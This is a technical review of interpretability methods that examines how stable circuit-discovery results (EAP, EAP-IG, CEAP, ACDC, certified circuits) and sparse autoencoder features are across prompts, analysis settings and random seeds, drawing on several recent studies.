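To find a circuit, the analyst writes pairs of prompts. The clean prompt calls for the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is as similar as possible without calling for it. In indirect object identification (IOI), a clean prompt is "Then, Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to", and the corrupted version replaces the second "Rachel" with a third name. In the Greater-Than task, "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 45, while the corrupted prompt starts the war in 1701, so almost any ending is valid. Subject-verb agreement,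 a third common task, pairs prompts such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". A metric $M$ then reduces the model's output to one number, such as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

Measuring the effect of every edge by patching would take over 32,000 runs of GPT-2 Small for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together:

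$$S_{\text{EAP}}(e)=\big(a_e(x_1)-a_e(x_0)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

Here $x_1$ is the clean prompt, $x_0$ is the corrupted one, and $a_e$ is the vector that edge $e$ carries. The score is the change in that vector multiplied by the metric's sensitivity to it. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The software averages each edge's score over all the prompt pairs, keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages up to a chosen cut-off, and drops any that don't lead to the output. Finally, to check faithfulness, the analyst runs the model on clean prompts with only the circuit's edges active and all other edges fixed at their corrupted values. Faithfulness is the share of the difference in $M$ between clean and corrupted prompts that the circuit preserves, so a perfect circuit scores 1.

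The weak point is the gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas patching makes a large one. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 2, and the metric rises with it one for one until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. The true effect is 1. The gradient is 1 at the start and 0 at the end, so the EAP score is either 2 or 0, depending on where one takes the gradient. A variant called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over $K$ points on a straight path between the two inputs:

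$$S_{\text{IG}}(e)=\big(a_e(x_1)-a_e(x_0)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e},\qquad x^k=x_0+\tfrac{k}{K}(x_1-x_0)$$

In the example, if the activation rises steadily along the path, the average gradient is ½ and the score is 1, which is correct.

### New prompts and new settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found in the same model vary. They first computed exact effects by patching every edge of GPT-2 Small. These effects varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean. With EAP, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An average over a limited set of prompts is therefore noisy, and because a cut-off decides which edges are kept, small differences between averages can produce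 different circuits.

They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 Small and in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta. In one test they made 100 new prompt sets by sampling from the original set with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out. In a second test they generated new prompts, and in a third they paraphrased the original ones. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

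| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
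| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

Surprisingly, resampling old prompts changes the circuits more than writing new ones does. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample, but the circuits also differ in quality between columns. For IOI on Llama, circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the full model on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for those from new prompts. Some of the instability in the first column may therefore come from circuits that never captured the behaviour. The perfect scores for GPT-2 Small are less impressive than they look, because its agreement circuit, found with the same method, consisted of a single edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only this single-edge circuit reaches it in the first column.

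Changing the settings had a larger effect. The seven configurations tested on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct differed in how they estimated the scores, whether they combined them by sum or median, and what they put in place of a removed edge. The lowest overlap between any configuration's circuit and the median circuit of the seven was 0.086 for Greater-Than and 0.071 for IOI.

The two indices are less precise than their three decimal places suggest, because the circuits were small. For Greater-Than, one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, and an index of 0.086 means that they shared three, since 3/(10 + 28 − 3) is 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. For IOI, circuits of nine and six edges shared one, and a second shared edge would have doubled the index to 0.15.

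The two Greater-Than circuits each disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so they are competing explanations of similar quality. The IOI circuits disagreed with it on at least 69 per cent, so neither explains much of the model's behaviour. On GPT-2 Small, IOI results were far less sensitive to the settings, and three of the configurations produced the same 20-edge circuit.

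When Méloux and colleagues varied everything at once for Greater-Than on GPT-2 Small, they obtained 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. The most frequent edge, from a late feed-forward block to the logits, was in 92 per cent of the circuits, the tenth most frequent in 62 per cent and the fiftieth in 49 per cent. So the circuits came from the same small part of the model but differed in which of its edges they included. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index, which counts every edge equally, can hide a stable core of edges when the others vary.

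### Thousands of analyses of one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied only GPT-2 Small on IOI but analysed it in thousands of ways. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst must make, including the scoring method, the metric, the cut-off and the replacement for removed edges, and took every option from published software. The plan, registered before the main experiment, had 18,480 combinations of these options. One scoring option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. No edge passed the cut-off in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

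A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement recorded whether the circuit was mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it involved few or many components. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28 per cent) was that it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers.

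The circuits overlapped very little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04, but much of this is due to their different sizes. A third had 10 edges and over a quarter had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.001, and such pairs make up 18 per cent of all pairs.

Circuit size also distorted the comparison with chance. Mahale built 1,000 versions of the collection, keeping the circuit sizes but choosing the edges at random. Statements from these random circuits disagreed 68 per cent of the time, so the real circuits looked less stable than random ones. But a random circuit with 1,000 edges touches every head and feed-forward block in the model, so it always yields the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, statements from the real circuits disagreed 27 per cent of the time and those from the random circuits 42 per cent.

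| Edges in the circuit | Disagreement, real circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Of the seven choices, the metric mattered most. Fixing it lowered the overall disagreement from 73 to 59 per cent, while fixing the treatment of removed edges lowered it by 3 percentage points. Fixing the seed, which in this study selects the prompts, lowered it by 0.1 points, so on this model and task the choice of prompts added almost nothing to the variation caused by the other choices.

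The 73 per cent applies to the grid and is not the probability that two experts would disagree, because real analysts don't pick settings at random and the options did not survive equally well. The cut-off rule rejected 78 per cent of the analyses with one metric and 0.3 per cent of those with another, so over half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four metrics. The 27 per cent for circuits of equal size is the fairer summary, and it is still high for something as coarse as where in the model a behaviour takes place. Whether it holds elsewhere is unknown. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

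### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits were interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should predict D. They varied the words from rare to very frequent and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

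They used ACDC, an older and slower method than EAP. It goes through the edges one at a time, replaces what each carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the model's output barely changes. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for words of different frequency had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37, but circuits from separate samples of words in the same frequency range had an index of only 0.39. Most of the difference between circuits therefore appears even within one frequency range, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

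The circuits nevertheless worked equally well. A circuit found on one sample of words was 99 to 102 per cent as accurate on another sample from the same frequency range as on its own. Makou and colleagues also took the edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range and added them to the edges common to all ranges. This raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the range where the edges had been found. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions (four frequency ranges and a control) alone recovered nearly the full accuracy.

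Redundancy can explain this. Suppose that either of two heads can pass on the same information. If ACDC tests head A first, it removes A because the model can do without it, and then has to keep head B. A slightly different set of prompts can reverse the choice. Both circuits are valid, but it would be wrong to claim that the model relies on B and not on A. In an earlier study that Makou and colleagues describe, Méloux and others enumerated every candidate circuit in small networks trained on logical functions. They found several that reproduced a network without error, and the number grew with network size.

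The test might have found no functional difference because it was too weak, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring a memorised answer. In these models, the same procedure detected circuits that differed in function. It could still miss small differences, since in the Pythia models it reliably detected only advantages of more than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

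Mahale disputes that this explains the results on IOI. If all the circuits did the same work, they should have succeeded and failed on the same prompts. They agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, which is barely more than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the two studies examined circuits of very different quality. Mahale's least accurate group was right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names, and circuits performing at chance would not be expected to make the same mistakes. In all but the smallest Pythia model, every circuit that Makou and colleagues found kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Their result supports stability of function among circuits that work, but not among circuits that pass a cut-off without being checked for faithfulness.

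### Steadier ways to search

Other researchers have tried to make the edges themselves more stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the problem to the formula for EAP-IG. It gives every point on the path the same weight, although an activation may change a lot on one stretch and hardly at all on another. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change that takes place there:

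$$S_{\text{CEAP}}(e)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}\cdot\big(a_e(x^{k+1})-a_e(x^k)\big)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 2 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and stays at 2 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. It contributes 2 to the metric. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 2 by the average gradient of ½ and gets 1, whereas CEAP gets 2. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the effect of patching them, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. Real transformers are more complicated than such sums, so the theorem makes CEAP more plausible but doesn't guarantee correct rankings.

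The experiments compared circuits found in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, using four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from a pool of about 10,000. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG, or about as much, at similar faithfulness. These results show how stable the edges are when prompts are resampled within one sentence template at a time.

Wu and colleagues found differences between templates that a better score did not remove. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits formed two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways. The clustering is good evidence that the variation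 is systematic rather than just noise. It is weaker evidence for different mechanisms, because the Pythia circuits for copying also differed in structure but performed the same function. However, Wu and colleagues report one case in which a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones when they applied it to another prompt.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. Their method deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs an ordinary search such as EAP-IG on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps an edge only if the edge appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and it leaves out edges on which the runs are divided. The guarantee covers up to $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

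$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

The formula holds because an edited prompt can only influence a run that doesn't delete it, and a run deletes all $r$ edited prompts with probability $p^r$. The edits can therefore shift an edge's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. With $p=0.99$ and $\tau=0.9$, fifty edits shift it by at most 0.395, so an edge with over 90 per cent of the votes keeps a majority, though it might no longer clear the original 90 per cent threshold.

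On GPT-2 Small, Anani and colleagues guaranteed stability against 8 to 59 edits, depending on the task and the test. Their circuits also became smaller, and for Greater-Than the share of edges needed for full accuracy fell from 4 to 1 per cent. The larger guarantees have the drawback that they rely on a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run from each set of 100.

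The paper's mean overlap of 0.97 between repeated runs comes from ResNet-101, an image classifier, and concerns circuits for ImageNet categories such as "digital watch". The runs used the same images and the same search and differed only in the random choice of images to delete, so an average over 1,000 deletions should come out almost the same each time. The figure shows that the voting procedure is repeatable, and the guarantee covers changes to the prompts. Neither applies when an analyst picks a different metric or scoring method, and those changes produced the lowest overlaps on Llama and much of the disagreement in Mahale's grid.

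### Choices inside the software

Some choices that affect a circuit are easy to overlook because libraries set them by default, such as what replaces a removed edge or component. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses an average over many prompts, and resample ablation uses the value from a corrupted prompt. When Makou and colleagues used resample ablation, the edges specific to one frequency range helped the model slightly more on that range than on the others, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. With mean ablation, the difference was not significant in any model. With zero ablation, it almost vanished, although zero ablation is a weak test for the larger models because their accuracy fell to near chance. An analyst who had used only resample ablation could have concluded that the edges had a small but real specialisation.

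If the corruption is random noise added to the token vectors, its strength matters too. Méloux and colleagues tested several noise amplitudes on GPT-2 Small and found that the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2.

The faithfulness check also involves a hidden choice between keeping only the selected edges active and keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Most studies do the latter, according to Makou and colleagues, and it can greatly inflate a circuit's measured faithfulness. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all conditions reached about 12 per cent accuracy when only those edges were active, and about 97 per cent when all outgoing edges of their components were kept.

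The effect of the check can also depend on the discovery method. ACDC circuits for Pythia-1.4B were 88 per cent accurate and EAP-IG circuits of the same size only 2 per cent accurate under the strict check. Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so the top edges need not form a connected path. Anani and colleagues found accurate circuits in GPT-2 Small with EAP-IG, but the number of edges it needs varies greatly between models and tasks.

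Faithfulness can be misleading for single prompts because it is a ratio. If the full model's metric changes by only 0.01 between the clean and corrupted prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.21, faithfulness is 0.21/0.01 = 21, even though the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues traced most of the extreme scores they saw to such small denominators. For one agreement prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one.

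Limited numerical precision also affected another popular metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is infinite if one distribution gives a token zero probability and the other doesn't. In theory a softmax never produces an exact zero, but a computer rounds very small numbers down to zero. Wu and colleagues got infinite values on Pythia-160M, and switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers did not prevent the exact zeros. They reported their main results with other metrics, and say that the experiments they completed with the divergence led to similar conclusions.

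Libraries may also rewrite a model's weights when they load it, for example by folding the gains of a normalisation layer into the next weight matrix. This shouldn't affect edge scores, apart from rounding, because it changes neither the residual stream nor the metric's sensitivity to it. Other rewrites preserve the model's output but can change the result of an ablation. In GPT-2, each head adds a learned constant to its value vectors, and because the attention weights sum to one, the constant always contributes the same amount to the head's output. If a library moves that contribution into an offset shared by the whole attention block, setting the head's output to zero no longer removes it. Resample ablation avoids this problem because the constant is the same for both prompts.

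In some studies, the software itself failed. Makou and colleagues abandoned the original ACDC code because its metric collapsed on Pythia models in early tests, and used a reimplementation in a library called AutoCircuit. Mahale also used AutoCircuit, and one of the seven scoring options crashed. All 220 attempts to use that option on IOI stopped with the same type of error, which came from the library's own code. Mahale did not fix the fault because the library was part of what the study was testing. The option accounts for the 2,640 planned analyses that never ran.

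## Sparse autoencoder features under different seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds a source of variation beyond the choice of prompts and settings, because its training starts from random weights. If a researcher finds a feature for legal citations in one SAE, they can check whether it comes back by training a second SAE on the same activations of the same model, changing only the SAE's seed. In one well-known comparison, 30 per cent of features came back, and in a later one with many more seeds, about 75 per cent did.

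### How an SAE learns its features

The input to an SAE is an activation vector $h$ from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. The SAE encodes this vector and then tries to rebuild it:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds one activation per feature, and nearly all of them are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1. The decoder multiplies the direction of every active feature by its activation and adds up the results. In a typical SAE for GPT-2, $h$ has 768 entries, and the SAE rebuilds it from 64 of 16,384 directions. Training minimises

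$$\mathcal{L}=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an optional penalty for using too many features.

SAE variants differ mainly in the function $\sigma$. The older variant uses ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. The penalty switches weak features off, but it also shrinks the activations of features that stay on, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. If the encoder computes (2.0, 0.3, −1.0, 1.2), ReLU gives (2.0, 0.3, 0, 1.2), and TopK with $k=2$ gives (2.0, 0, 0, 1.2). JumpReLU, a newer variant, learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.

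### When two features count as the same

Features, like neurons, come in an arbitrary order, so researchers have to match them before comparing two SAEs. They usually match features by the cosine similarity of their directions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which chooses the pairs that make the average similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both runs chose the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, and called the rest orphans.

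Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used nearest neighbours instead. They looked for the most similar decoder direction in the other SAE and counted a match if the similarity was at least 0.7, even if two features then had the same partner. This is cheaper and makes it practical to compare many SAEs. With one SAE as the anchor and $N$ others for comparison, the reappearance rate of feature $i$ is

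$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j\,\cos\!\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's direction in the anchor, the $e_j^{(k)}$ are the directions in the $k$-th other SAE, and the bracket is 1 if there is a match and 0 otherwise. A feature with matches in 76 of 95 other SAEs has a rate of 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

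Two features are very unlikely to reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 by chance, even though this allows an angle of about 46 degrees, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another, and no pair reached 0.7. Pairs with higher similarity also tend to have more similar meanings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the similarity of paired features' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

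### Why one study found 30 per cent and another 75

The 30 per cent comes from Llama 3 8B, where Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the output of a feed-forward block. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,000 features, 42 per cent were shared. The share fell when they made the dictionary larger or raised $k$, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. This may explain why some earlier findings were more optimistic. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported that their training runs were robust to a change of seed, but according to Paulo and Belrose, such results came from smaller SAEs with ReLU.

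Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with $k=64$. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

The mean reappearance rate is the average share of one SAE's features that have a match in another, so it measures much the same thing as the 30 per cent. But the two studies used different models and took activations from different places, the Llama dictionary was eight times as large, and Paulo and Belrose required the encoder vectors to match as well. The choice between one-to-one assignment and nearest neighbours explains little of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their matching with the Hungarian algorithm and got nearly the same set of matched features (a Jaccard index of 0.978), and Paulo and Belrose report that switching rules hardly changed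 their result.

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary at layer 7, the share of stable features fell from 45 to 43 per cent in GPT-2 and from 51 to 32 per cent in Pythia-160M. The low figure for Llama may therefore be due as much to the model as to dictionary size, and the published comparisons don't separate the two.

The type of SAE made a large difference even when the model, layer and dictionary size were the same. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for layer 7 of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

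| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but the worst at reconstruction. However, SAEs that reconstruct activations equally well can differ in stability. JumpReLU with 93 active features reconstructed the activations as well as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable features.

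Raising $k$ too far can make almost all features unstable. In TopK SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds, 64 per cent of features reappeared in both other runs at $k=64$, 56 per cent at $k=128$ and 3.4 per cent at $k=256$. Pythia-70M's activation vectors have only 512 entries, so an SAE with 256 active features is barely sparse. Most features at $k=256$ were almost never active, but even of the rest, only about 16 per cent were stable.

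Song and colleagues instead found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs. On Pythia-160M, matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in their TopK SAEs and a lower average in their ReLU SAEs. These are best-case scores, because the team chose each type's settings to maximise this average. The ReLU SAEs also had more rarely active features, which lowered their average. The three studies that found either ReLU or TopK more consistent used different tuning and measures, and nobody has yet reconciled their results.

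In the experiments by Paulo and Belrose, by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues, every run saw the same data in the same order, so the seed changed only the starting weights. As Lim and colleagues point out, this probably makes the features easier to match. SAEs trained on different data, or on the same data in a different order, would probably agree less. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

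### What the unstable features do

Any account of the model based on one SAE would be unreliable if the features that fail to reappear under other seeds mattered as much as the rest. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues zero-ablated selected features and measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

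Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so the test masked four unstable features for every stable one. This more than made up for the difference in frequency. Masking the unstable features still changed both measures only slightly, while masking the stable ones did much more damage. The stable features therefore carry most of the signal on ordinary text. The test is less informative about rare situations, because a feature that is important in one context out of a million hardly affects an average.

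Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable features often mention spelling, as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Stable features more often respond to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable features. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

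Paulo and Belrose found that shared features had better explanations on average, but a considerable number of orphans had good ones too. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active, but its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

### Different axes for the same plane

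A feature can fail to reappear even though the new SAE represents the same information. Suppose that some of a model's activations fill a plane evenly. SAE A covers the plane with four features that point east, north, west and south. SAE B uses north-east, north-west, south-west and south-east. Both can rebuild the point (3, 1) exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=2.83\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}+1.41\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\-0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

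SAE A represents the point 3 units east and 1 unit north with an activation of 3 on its east feature and 1 on its north feature. SAE B represents the same point with 2.83 on north-east and 1.41 on south-east. Every other point in the plane also needs at most two features from either SAE, so training does not favor one set of axes, and the random starting weights determine which set an SAE learns. A researcher who inspects the two SAEs will describe different features, although both SAEs represent the same plane.

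The nearest directions in this example are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71, which just passes the usual threshold. In three dimensions, the nearest directions can fall below the threshold. For example, (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2) are perpendicular to one another, and each has a cosine of 0.67 with the nearest original axis. Two SAEs that used these two sets of axes, with one feature for each direction along every axis, would reconstruct every point equally well, but none of their features would match under this threshold.

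Sparse data can determine which features an SAE learns. If every activation lay on the east–west or north–south line, SAE A would need one feature at a time and SAE B would need two. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ would then have to learn A's axes to reconstruct all the data. Song and colleagues use a theorem that generalises this idea. It assumes that two TopK SAEs reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly, and that within each SAE no two different sets of at most $k$ feature activations produce the same output. The two SAEs must then have the same features, apart from their order and scale.

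Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. The TopK SAE with $k=64$ in the table leaves 11 per cent of the variance unexplained. The right number of features is also unknown, and spare capacity can make runs agree less. In one simulation by Song and colleagues, the data had 80 true features and the SAE had room for 160. Each run recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average cosine between runs was only 0.77, because several learned directions could represent the same true feature.

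Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the axis problem in GPT-2. They computed the directions that best summarise the unstable features of one SAE, and these directions summarised the unstable features of the other SAEs nearly as well. The unstable features therefore spanned largely the same subspace across seeds, even though the individual features changed. A simulation showed that the mechanism can produce this pattern. Of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 had independent directions and 20 lay in one shared plane. Across seeds, the SAE features for the 80 matched almost perfectly, while those for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

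In GPT-2, however, the unstable features occupy a region much larger than a plane. Their effective rank is 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for equally large sets of stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary reappeared under other seeds more often than isolated ones, which also fits this account poorly. They had expected crowded features to be less stable, since a crowded region should leave more room for different choices of axes. Crowded features might merely have been more likely to have some direction within the matching threshold, so Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation between the activations of a stable feature and its match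 was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches seem genuine.

Crowding is useful because a researcher can measure it without training a second SAE. In randomly chosen pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable feature was more crowded 82 per cent of the time. A classifier that combined crowding with five other statistics from the same run reached 87 per cent, while activation frequency alone reached 61 per cent.

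### Making SAEs agree

The most direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. The average score of its automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but two benchmark scores for how cleanly features separate concepts fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. The further training also made some of the chosen features less stable, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

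Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the features and average the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs:

$$\hat h=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat h^{(j)}$$

Combining the dictionaries from $J$ runs reduces the random error in the reconstruction, but the combined dictionary is $J$ times as large and still contains the features that only one run found.

Another approach, from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), builds each feature direction from the data. It summarises the activations as 32,000 cluster centres and requires each direction to be a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction. On DINOv2, an image model, the average cosine between matched features from different seeds rose from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927 with this method, while the share of variance explained barely changed (89.5 against 89.3 per cent).

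Part of this gain may come from initialization. In the published pseudocode, every run starts with each feature placed on a particular cluster centre. If the runs share their centres, their dictionaries are identical before training begins, so training the anchored SAEs involves less randomness. It is also uncertain whether the method works for language, because Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction on text activations.

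A third group of methods puts the features in order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the SAE to reconstruct the input from its first feature alone, from its first two, and so on. In their loss, $\Lambda_\ell$ deletes everything after the first $\ell$ features, and the average runs over different values of $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\,\big\|h-W_{\text{dec}}\,\Lambda_\ell\,\text{TopK}(z)\big\|^2$$

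Matching features across seeds already ignores their order, so a fixed order helps only if it also changes the features' directions, which it can do when some directions matter more than others. For example, if points in a plane are spread out further from east to west than from north to south, a first feature that has to reconstruct them alone does so best along the east–west line. Ordering doesn't help if the points are spread evenly in every direction, because no direction is then better for the first feature.

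On simulated data with a clear order of importance, ordered SAEs raised agreement between seeds from 0.572 to 0.664 and agreement with the true features from 0.479 to 0.814. On Gemma-2 2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 features were compared with Matryoshka SAEs, an existing design that orders features in a few nested groups. The early features of the ordered SAEs were more consistent across seeds than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but the dictionary as a whole was less consistent.

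### Features of random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features have convincing explanations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made copies with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and trained TopK SAEs on the activations of both the originals and the copies.

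A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. The same model then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the marks were in the right places. In many settings, especially in the larger models, random networks scored similarly to trained ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred. The scores then dropped to near chance, so the test can detect features that have no pattern.

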